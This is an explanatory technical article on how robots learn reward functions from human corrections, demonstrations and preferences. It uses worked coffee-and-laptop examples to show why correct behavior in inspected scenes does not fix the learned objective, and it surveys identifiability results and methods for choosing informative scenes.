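# Correcting a robot's behavior in inspected cases without correcting its learned objective

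## Correcting a robot after watching it act

In learning from corrections, a person watches a robot perform a task and changes what looks wrong. The person may push the arm onto another path, take over the controls, or say what to do differently. The robot then adjusts its behavior and, in many systems, its objective, which is the rule it uses to score outcomes. The teacher does not need to know how to program or to state the objective exactly. However, the teacher can see and correct only the robot's behavior and cannot see its objective, so a robot may behave well in every situation the teacher has checked and still have an objective that leads to bad behavior elsewhere.

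Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) write in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that robot controllers traditionally treat a person's push as a disturbance and learn nothing from it. The arm gives way while the person pushes and returns to its planned path as soon as they let go. The paper's alternative is based on the observation that people often push robots on purpose. If someone deliberately moves the arm, the planned path was probably wrong, and so was the objective that produced it.

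### Reward functions and what goes into them

Variants of a scene in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it recur in the research. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), an arm delivers a coffee mug in a space with a table, a laptop and a person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), an arm carries a cup across a cluttered tabletop.

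One complete path of the arm, with the states it passes through and the actions it takes, is a *trajectory*. A *feature* is a measured aspect of behavior. Merker and colleagues use four: the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that says how much the feature counts and, by its sign, whether more of it is good or bad. The *reward function*, or objective, adds up the weighted features:

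R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i summed over the states in τ, and θᵢ is the weight of feature i. The robot searches for the trajectory with the highest R. A *cost function* is R with the sign reversed, so the robot searches for the trajectory with the lowest value.

A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its action in each state. The arm may get its policy by planning, which means computing the best trajectory under its reward function and then following it. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, on the real arm or in simulation, that a person can watch or a program can score. Someone watching the arm sees only individual rollouts and has to infer the reward function from them.

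Learning a reward function is harder than storing good paths, but the function also applies where no stored path fits. Losey and colleagues describe a person who has corrected a robot arm to move closer to one table. If the robot has learned a weight for the distance to tables, it will also move closer to a second table, where nobody has corrected it. An error in the weight carries over just as easily. Another reason to learn the function is that people can seldom write it down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, which an expert can demonstrate even though it is hard to specify how to trade off the various aims.

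### How a robot learns a reward from people

Working back from behavior to a reward goes by the name of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way: it starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and they already pointed to a difficulty, namely that the same behavior is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The classic input is a *demonstration*, in which the person performs the whole task, for instance by guiding the passive arm from start to finish. The learner usually assumes that people are good but imperfect at getting what they want, and so gives each trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

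P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

A standard learner looks for the weights under which the demonstrated trajectories are most probable. Merker and colleagues use the example of a coffee cup to show how this can go wrong. A demonstrator who is busy keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances. The learner infers from that variation that the laptop matters little, although the person may care about it a good deal and have been too busy with the cup to attend to it.

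A robot can also learn from *preferences* by showing a person two or more trajectories and asking which is better. These answers are easy to give, but a choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit, as Hwang and colleagues point out, and learning a single reward function this way often takes thousands of questions. With *corrections*, the robot performs the task and the person changes part of the motion. The learner then shifts the weights so that the corrected trajectory scores better than the planned one. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, stress that this evidence is relative, since the corrected path has to be better than what the robot was about to do but may be no more than an acceptable recovery from a bad position. A correction can also have effects the person didn't intend. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment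 Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, start from the example of someone dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these effects could have been the intended one.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, bring the three sources together. Demonstrations outline the whole task, corrections refine a stretch of it, and preferences rank finished attempts. If the robot has the right features in advance, and if the kinds of feedback are independent of one another once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods:

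P(θ | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(C | θ) · P(Q | θ) · P(θ)

D, C and Q stand for the demonstrations, corrections and preferences, and P(θ) for how plausible the weights were beforehand. Feedback shifts belief toward the weights that make it likely. Two settings of the weights that make all of the feedback equally likely, however, keep whatever odds they had at the start, however much feedback of that sort the robot collects. (Mehta and Losey themselves go on to drop the fixed features and train a neural network that scores states directly.)

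### Why robots show what they have learned

A person teaching a robot has to know when to stop. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. They survey ways of closing it, including augmented-reality displays, vibrating wristbands and sentences in plain language. The most direct way is to let the robot act. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) say the purpose of showing behavior is to let people anticipate what the robot will do in situations where they have never seen it act. To do this, people need at least a rough grasp of the robot's objective, though they don't need to be able to write the function down. For example, a passenger who knows that a self-driving car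 prioritizes safety far above speed can expect it to brake hard to merge behind another car.

A robot's behavior can also give the false impression that it is learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its scripted movements, gaze and prompt responses made it appear to learn. The teachers modified their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing, but none of this affected what the robot did later. The survey was preliminary and not systematic, but it fits the general situation, in which teachers have no access to the robot's internal state and judge its learning by what it visibly does.

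Even a robot that does learn can mislead an onlooker through its choice of what to show. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes and is unsure only how high to carry them. To settle the height quickly, it shows a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that does not, and the person concludes that it is also unsure about the stacking. In the paper's tests, people learned no more about the robot's learning from questions it chose purely for its own information than from random questions.

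Watching a robot act may not help people much with the next round of teaching either. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug, after telling them all the same four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop, and stay away from people. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first performed a rollout under its current reward function, or first named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then retrained the reward function and scored the trajectories it selected. On a normalized scale, the score rose by an average of 0.021 after an explanation, fell by 0.016 after a rollout, and fell by 0.018 with no guidance; the difference between the last two was not significant. The group and the effects were small, and the explanation condition had another advantage because the learner could give extra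 weight to the named feature. But people who knew the aims and had just watched the arm move gave demonstrations that were no more useful than those given without guidance.

A robot can also face too many situations for a person to watch them all. Suppose that the laptop, the cup's starting point and its destination can each be at any of 200 places on the table. That makes 200 × 200 × 200, or 8 million, scenes. At ten seconds per rollout, a person would need about two and a half years without sleep to watch them all, and a second object or a moving person would multiply the number again. In their review, Habibian and colleagues also consider it too time-consuming to watch an arm in every state, and describe methods that pick out a few critical states, where departing from the policy would greatly reduce the reward. They note that showing many such states overloads the viewer, while showing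 only a few may not be enough to capture the policy.

A person has limited time to watch a robot, and many scenes reveal little about its objective. Huang and colleagues observe that on an empty highway, a self-driving car keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance from other cars. A passenger could watch an hour of such driving and learn nothing about that trade-off. A person who checks a robot therefore sees only a sample of its behavior. The *inspected cases*, the situations in which the person has seen the behavior and could correct it, may not include the ones that would expose a wrong objective.

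### Scene A: the coffee and the laptop

A small version of the coffee task has few enough numbers to check by hand. The arm chooses the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = length + a × (passes over laptop) + b × (passes over table center)

Each "passes over" feature is 1 if the path crosses the named thing and 0 otherwise, and a and b are the weights. In scene A, the laptop is exactly at the center of the table, and the arm can take either of two paths.

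| Path in scene A | Length | Passes over laptop | Passes over center | Cost with a = 0, b = 0 | Cost with a = 4, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Detour | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The robot starts with a = 0 and b = 0, so only path length counts, and it carries the coffee straight over the laptop. The person's true weights are a = 4 and b = 0. The person would accept up to four extra units of path length to keep coffee away from the laptop, but does not care about the center of the table itself. With these weights, the straight path has a total penalty of 14 and the detour 12, so the person moves the arm onto the detour. The next time scene A comes up, the robot takes the detour without help, and the person finds nothing to correct.

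Several changes inside the robot could produce this result. For example, it may have stored the detour for this one scene and left both weights at zero, or it may have learned a = 4 and b = 0. In scene A, the robot moves in exactly the same way after either change. A *patch* is a change that fixes behavior in the inspected cases, whether or not the objective is now right. A *repair* is a change after which the learned objective ranks behaviors as the person does, even in cases nobody inspected. The stored detour is only a patch, because once the laptop is somewhere the stored path does not cover, the robot falls back on its zero weights and will carry coffee over the laptop whenever that is the shortest way. Learning a = 4 and b = 0 is a repair.

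A patch such as the stored detour is good enough if the laptop never moves and the arm never does another job. The difference between a patch and a corrected objective matters only to the extent that the robot meets cases outside the sample. But people tend to expect more than a patch. Habibian and colleagues remark in their review that someone who has shown a robot how to behave in a particular situation naturally expects it to understand that situation from then on.

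With only two weights, a person could print a and b, but to judge them they would need to know how much a laptop is worth in units of path length. Inspecting the weights is harder when the reward function is a neural network, because its thousands of parameters do not each stand for something like a laptop. Researchers have a similar problem. Wang and Fitzgerald learned functions from 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised an arm in pick-and-place trials. They could not compare these functions with what the people valued, because nobody can observe that directly, so they tested whether the functions helped to infer the goal of the task and to predict how soon a person would step in. The coffee example gives the true weights, so we can check any conclusion drawn from the robot's behavior. The person at the table has to judge the objective from one scene, one correction, and the detour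 the robot then took.

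## How many objectives fit the same corrected behavior

A correction gives the learner a comparison between the corrected path and the planned one. Let w stand for the whole list of weights θ₁ to θₖ, and φ(τ) for the list of feature totals of a trajectory τ. If the corrected path earns at least as much reward as the planned one, then

w · (φ(corrected) − φ(planned)) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature and adding the products. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the inequality from the usual assumption that people choose well but imperfectly. As their errors go to zero, only the inequality remains, and it is the same whether a person prefers the new path slightly or strongly.

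The inequality restricts the weights to a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. After several corrections, the weights must lie in all of the half-spaces at once. The region they share is a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves each inequality true.

The *consistent reward set* contains all reward functions under which the observed or corrected behavior is optimal. Ng and Russell described this set for a complete policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Brown and Niekum (2018) restated the result for weighted features in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every state, taking the policy's action must lead to at least as much reward as taking any other action and then following the policy. Each pair of a state and an alternative action restricts the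 feature weights to one half-space. A correction gives only one half-space, because it compares the new path only with the path the robot had planned, so it rules out fewer reward functions than a full proof of optimality would.

New data can shrink the set of objectives that fit, but cannot enlarge it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for data from several imperfect demonstrators and gives an exact condition for when one more demonstrator makes the set strictly smaller. How fast the set shrinks depends on the kind of feedback. Larian and colleagues tested each kind separately by giving a simulated learner five pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set, since each one implies many inequalities, followed by comparisons between two trajectories, corrections, and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback,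 comparisons left the smallest set and corrections the second smallest, but they also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity.

### Why similar corrections teach little

With two features, each possible ratio of the weights is a direction on a circle. One correction leaves 180 of the 360 degrees of possible objectives. A second correction that changes the features in nearly the same proportions, with a direction 10 degrees from the first, removes only 10 degrees more and leaves 170. Ninety-eight further corrections with directions between those two would remove nothing, so a hundred corrections would still leave 170 degrees, while two corrections at right angles would leave 90.

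In more dimensions, each correction at right angles to all the earlier ones halves the set of directions that still fit, so m of them leave a fraction 1/2ᵐ. Ten such corrections leave 1/1,024, but the objectives that remain can still differ widely. If there are ten features and each correction changes only one of them, the corrections determine the sign of every weight but not the weights' relative sizes. An objective that puts almost all its weight on the laptop and one that puts almost all its weight on keeping the cup upright both fit.

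*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) describes a method in which each correction rules out some of the weights the robot's objective could have. How much a correction rules out depends on its direction and on the robot's weights at the time. The starting situation also matters. Brown and Niekum show this with a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, where the teacher prefers to avoid grey. A demonstration from one starting cell leaves open the possibility that grey cells are no worse than white ones. A single demonstration from the top right cell, where the teacher has to go around the grey cell, narrows the weights as far as the complete policy would.

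Some researchers measure ambiguity by the volume of the remaining set. Brown and Niekum point out that this volume can be zero even when the set contains a wide range of objectives. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two resulting inequalities combine into an equation, which flattens the set into a sheet with no volume. A small volume also doesn't limit how much reward the robot could lose by acting on the wrong objective in the set.

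### Scene B: the laptop at the edge

In scene A, the person moved the arm from the straight path, which has a cost of 10 + a + b, to the detour, which has a cost of 12. The correction therefore requires only that a + b ≥ 2. The boundary, a + b = 2, does not pass through the origin because path length has a fixed weight of 1. Since the straight path passes over both the laptop and the center of the table, scene A does not show which of the two the person minded.

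In scene B, the laptop stands at the edge of the table, under the detour. The straight path still crosses the center but no longer the laptop, so its cost is 10 + b, and the detour's cost is 12 + a. The detour has the lower cost when b − a is greater than 2, and the robot then carries coffee over the laptop.

| Weights | Scene A: straight | Scene A: detour | Scene B: straight | Scene B: detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
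| a = 4, b = 0 (the person's) | 14 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| a = 0, b = 4 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 |

All three objectives give exactly the same costs in scene A. In scene B, a robot with the weights in the bottom row avoids the center of the table, which the person doesn't care about, and carries the coffee over the laptop.

Suppose that before the correction, every pair of weights a and b between 0 and 4 is equally likely. The pairs form a square with an area of 16. Those that cause failure in scene B, where b − a > 2, fill a triangle in one corner with an area of 2, so the chance of failure in that scene is 2/16, or 12.5 percent. The correction rules out failure in scene A by removing the pairs with a + b < 2, which fill another triangle with an area of 2. It removes none of the pairs that cause failure in scene B, since those all have b above 2. They now make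 up 2/14 of the remaining pairs, so the chance of failure in scene B rises slightly, to 14.3 percent.

More corrections in scene A make failure in scene B more likely. Suppose that the person makes occasional mistakes, and that these become less frequent in a known way as the gap between the two costs grows. After enough repetitions, the robot could work out the gap, and from it the exact sum a + b = 4. The remaining pairs lie on a line from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and b − a exceeds 2 on a quarter of that line. Unlimited data from scene A would thus double the original chance of failure in scene B, to 25 percent.

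One correction in scene B removes the dangerous triangle and leaves an area of 12, but the robot can still fail in other scenes. If the arm's start and destination shift so that the straight path crosses the laptop but misses the center, that path has a penalty of 10 + a, while the detour's penalty is still 12. The robot then carries the coffee over the laptop for every pair with a below 2. These pairs fill an area of 4, a third of the area left after two successful corrections.

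The percentages depend on the assumption that all pairs are equally likely, but the inequalities do not. Scene A constrains the sum of a and b, while scene B constrains their difference, which no amount of evidence about the sum can determine.

### Differences that change nothing

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every weight in a reward function by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's choices, and neither does adding the same constant to the reward of every step in a task that runs indefinitely.

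A less obvious case is *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number h(s), and add to the reward of each step from s to s′ the quantity

γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose h is 5 over the middle of the table and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring the discount, the arm gains 5 points when it enters the middle and loses them when it leaves. Over a whole path, these gains and losses cancel except for the values of h at the two ends, so the ranking of paths between two given points doesn't change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recall a theorem from 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping may look very different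 on paper, but the robot behaves the same under both. Researchers who compare reward functions therefore look for distance measures that ignore potential shaping.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Ambiguity about the true reward is harmless for a given purpose if all reward functions that would have produced the same data also give the same result when used for that purpose. In the coffee example, the data are the correction in scene A. The ambiguity between a = 4 and b = 4 is harmless if the robot only plans in scene A, but not if it also plans in scene B. Whether a robot has learned enough therefore depends on both what people have taught it and where they will use it.

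### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues use the same test to work out what a learner could know after an infinite amount of each kind of data. If the teacher always acts optimally and the learner sees only the teacher's trajectories, the reward in states the teacher never visits can be almost anything, as long as it does not make entering them attractive from the states the teacher does visit. These unvisited states are the formal counterpart of uninspected cases. The learner can tell that the teacher stayed away from them, but hardly anything about what would be best for a robot that ended up there.

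A teacher who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who makes none. If the teacher chooses better actions more often, and in a known way, the frequencies of the mistakes show how much better one action is than another, as they did for the sum a + b. In a fixed environment, such a teacher's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change called *S′-redistribution* in the paper, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

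Suppose that when a robot sets down a cup on an unsteady table, the cup stays upright half the time and tips over half the time. A reward of 10 for upright and −10 for tipped averages 0, and so does a reward of −10 for upright and 10 for tipped. No behavior on this table can distinguish the two. On a steadier table, where the cup stays upright nine times out of ten, the first reward averages 8 and the second −8, and a robot with the second would avoid setting the cup down. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the actions can be given any average rewards by some reward function that fits all the old data. This particular problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because S′-redistribution, which shifts reward between outcomes while keeping the average the same, then changes nothing.

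*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies that simpler kind of reward and still finds that many reward functions fit the same behavior. It assumes that the teacher's choices include a known amount of randomness and that the learner knows the teacher's entire policy. For any choice of long-run values v(s), one number per state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. Counting makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities have to add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. For a robot with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the reward has 4,000 unknowns and the policy supplies 3,000 numbers, which leaves 1,000 that can't be recovered from behavior in that environment.

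Behavior reflects a mixture of what an action earns now and what it makes possible later, and data from a second setting can separate the two. As a simplified example, suppose an action earns x now and y one step later, and a learner can work out the discounted total x + γy. If the total is 5 when γ is 0.5 and 5.8 when γ is 0.9, then y must be 2 and x must be 4. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the same reward drives behavior under two different discount factors, or in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to a harmless added constant. They define "enough" by a condition on a system of linear equations. They also warn that if the two environments are barely different, the equations have a unique solution in principle, but small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

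This encouraging result favors demonstrations in different environments over repeated demonstrations in the same one. A teacher can move the laptop more easily than they can change how much they discount the future. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the learner choose the environments in which it asks for demonstrations. However, the theorem of Cao and colleagues requires the learner to know the teacher's probability of taking every action in every state of both environments, and how random the teacher is. Pushing a robot arm a few times provides far less information than that.

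### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Each of these results assumes something about how people turn their goals into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

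Without further assumptions, a person's reward function cannot be determined from their behavior. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy, so every reward function fits every behavior. Someone who pushes the arm away from the laptop may be acting sensibly to protect it, or may want coffee on it and be systematically wrong about how to get it there. More observations do not help, because the second explanation can match the first in every scene. Moving the laptop resolved the ambiguity about the coffee weights, but it does not resolve this one.

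Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner cannot solve this problem by preferring simple explanations, however complicated the second explanation may seem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that three bad explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In the second, the person gets a point for every action they actually take and is perfectly rational. In the third, the person loses a point for every such action and is perfectly anti-rational. A short program can build each of these from the policy alone. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R), which describes a person with the opposite goals who always pursues them backwards. The counterpart's program needs only two extra minus signs, so a learner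 that prefers short programs cannot reliably tell a person from their opposite.

The sensible explanation has to include a great deal about how people go wrong, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper conjectures, based on an informal argument, that this explanation is probably more complex than the bad ones. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest program.

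People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so the inference must be possible in some sense. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They attribute it to shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, which they call *normative assumptions*, and argue that a machine needs some of these from a source other than observed behavior. The half-space inequality already contains one, namely that a person who moves the arm moves it toward something they prefer. This assumption is very safe when the person is pushing a coffee cup away from a laptop, but less safe when they have misjudged the scene or cannot push the arm where they would like it to go.

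A milder version of the problem does not need anti-rational people. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who discount the future *hyperbolically*, which much behavioral research finds describes humans better than a constant discount factor. A reward t steps away then counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. In their example, k is 1, buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits one step after exercising are worth 30. Before buying, the plan to buy the membership and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer could easily conclude that the person values buying the membership for its own sake.

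The paper's theorems go further than the example, showing that the ambiguity can remain even if the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts. In nearly every environment of the kind studied, a second reward function leads to the same behavior by the person but has different optimal policies for a robot with an ordinary discount factor, unless that factor matches the person's discount over the first step. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude from such results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody will fully remove either the ambiguity or the errors in the assumed model of human behavior, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

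### Whether a prior or a default choice closes the gap

A robot may not need certainty about its objective to behave well. A learner can start with a *prior*, a judgment of how plausible each objective is before any data arrive, and most objectives in the consistent set are implausible. For example, few people care whether a cup crosses the exact center of a table. If the designers rule out that concern by setting b to 0, the correction in scene A implies that a is at least 2, and the robot then behaves properly in all three coffee scenes.

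This works, and it may be enough in narrow tasks. But the knowledge came from the designers. The correction did not help choose between a = 4 and b = 4, since both make it equally likely. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares this with physics. If two theories of gravity always make identical predictions, data will never change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used to make predictions. Two objectives that have matched so far, however, can still lead a robot to do different things later. A wrong prior can then make the robot act wrongly, and corrections in familiar scenes do not expose the error.

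Many methods pick one objective from the set using a default rule instead of a stated prior. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by as much as possible. In scene A, the detour wins by a + b − 2, which depends only on the total penalty, not on how it is divided between the laptop and the center. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that such rules generally lack a justification outside the application that inspired them. The paper chooses a reward by minimizing the average error over the consistent set.

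Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticize the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the feedback and treating it as the true one. They propose calculating the largest loss each option could have under any reward in the set, then choosing the option for which that loss is smallest. The method also gives the size of this worst-case loss, so people can see whether the feedback was sufficient for the job.

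In their simulation, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of objects on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always moving right over one of always moving left. The true value is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, all free of errors, the rewards that still fitted the feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so it was still unclear which policy Alice preferred. The robust method reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the set could have been off by as much as 1.64.

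*Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by acting on its learned objective instead of the true one. In the coffee example, after the correction in scene A and with both weights between 0 and 4, the straight path in scene B has a worst-case regret of 2 (at a = 0, b = 4), and the detour has a worst-case regret of 6 (at a = 4, b = 0). The robust rule therefore picks the straight path, and the laptop stays dry. Averaging also picks the straight path, because each weight averages about 2.2 over the remaining pairs, which makes that path's reward 2 higher than the detour's.

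Suppose the designers are less sure about the center of the table and allow b to be anything up to 20. The true weights are still in the set, and the correction in scene A is the same. The straight path's worst-case regret rises to 18 and the detour's stays at 6, so the robust rule sends the coffee over the laptop. The average of b rises to about 10.2, so the averaging rule also sends the coffee over the laptop. Both rules had made the right choice only because of the earlier upper limit on b.

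If the worst case is still too bad, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback where possible, and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee. For the coffee robot, another correction in scene A would leave both worst cases unchanged, but one correction in scene B would reduce the worst-case regret of the straight path there to zero, whatever the upper limit on b.

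## Choosing which situations the robot shows

In the coffee example, the person corrected the arm in scene A because that scene happened to come up. If the robot or its designers choose the next scene, they can work out beforehand how much they would learn from the person's response. The pairs of weights that still fit after the correction in scene A cover a total area of 14. They all lead to the detour in that scene, so showing it again would not help distinguish between them. In scene B they lead to different behavior, and a person watching a robot with a = 0 and b = 4 would have seen the mistake and could have corrected it.

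A scene is informative to the extent that the remaining objectives disagree about it. Suppose a share p of them leads to one path and the rest to the other, and the person reliably shows which path is right. On average, the response is then worth

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is zero if all the objectives agree and reaches its maximum of one bit if they split evenly. The table also includes the shifted scene, in which the arm's start and destination have moved so that the straight path crosses the laptop but misses the center of the table.

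| Next scene | Area that leads to the straight path | Area that leads to the detour | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A again | 0 | 14 | 0 bits |
| Scene B | 12 | 2 | 0.59 bits |
| Shifted scene | 6 | 8 | 0.99 bits |

The shifted scene is a better choice than scene B, though either would have exposed the error. The person wants the detour in the shifted scene, which rules out every pair with a below 2. Since b is at most 4, no remaining pair has b − a above 2, so none of them fail in scene B. If the robot shows scene B first, a third of the pairs that remain after the correction still fail in the shifted scene. This advantage depends on the upper limit on b. If b can be as high as 20, three quarters of the pairs that survive both scene A and the shifted scene still fail in scene B, and the robot should show scene B next.

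A person who watches typical scenes finds such errors slowly. If one scene in a hundred exposes the error, a person has to watch 69 randomly chosen scenes for an even chance of seeing it.

### How many environments an experimenter needs

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of states. In each environment, the experimenter sees the complete policy of an agent that acts optimally. The method has two stages:

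1. The experimenter finds the best and the worst state by pairing states off. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, and its choice shows which one it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
2. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Its choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble. The experimenter then adjusts α and repeats, halving the range of possible values each time.

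With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an error of one thousandth of the reward scale, about 30 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten for the gambles. The experimenter then knows the reward except for its unit and zero point.

The number is so low because each environment reveals a choice in all 1,000 states, whereas a push on the arm gives only one comparison. Also, nobody can build a table on which one movement sends the cup to the best or worst state with a chosen probability. Amin and Singh themselves call unlimited control over the environment unrealistic.

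They therefore also consider an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments. A *greedy* rule picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the consistent reward set, whichever behavior the agent shows. Choosing only one step ahead in this way is close to optimal. If some method can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of it using at most n · ln(V/ε), where V is an upper bound on the starting volume. The proof uses the fact that an environment never rules out more objectives later in the sequence than it would have ruled out earlier.

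Amin and Singh tested the rule on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could only add or remove walls. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Learning from a single maze left an error above 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and the best settings. Varying the maze accounted for most of the improvement, and choosing the mazes well removed most of the remaining error.

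Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, move closer to the situation of someone supervising a robot. The robot acts in a series of tasks, and the person shows the right behavior only when the robot's policy falls short by more than ε. If the robot can choose the tasks, the number it needs grows as log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. If the tasks simply arrive, the robot can keep a region of possible weights, act on the weights at its center, and cut the region through the center after each mistake. The number of mistakes then has a ceiling of

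2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

where d is now the number of features. With weights between −1 and 1, suitably scaled features and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 175 mistakes for four features and about 1,065 for ten. These are worst-case figures, but no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case.

A limit on the number of mistakes does not guarantee that the robot learns the objective. If the same task keeps recurring, the robot can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes without learning anything more about the weights. Amin and colleagues prove that the robot's weights are accurate to within ε once no possible task could cause another mistake. A person who has stopped making corrections knows only that the robot has made no further mistakes on the tasks it has been given so far. If the robot cannot choose its tasks, it cannot seek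 out those that would reveal its remaining errors.

### Looking for scenes where the current objective may fail

Engineers who write a reward by hand have the same problem. They adjust the weights until a car drives well in a few traffic scenes, later come across a scene in which it drives badly, and adjust the weights again. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, propose a system that brings such scenes forward, before the car is on the road. It treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true ones, valid only for the scenes the designer had in mind:

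P(designer's weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behavior in those scenes)

The number β represents the designer's skill. Many possible true weights could explain a designer's choice that worked in three scenes, so the true weights remain uncertain. The system then calculates, for each new scene in a random batch, how much that uncertainty would fall on average if the designer set the weights again taking that scene into account. It proposes the scene with the largest expected fall.

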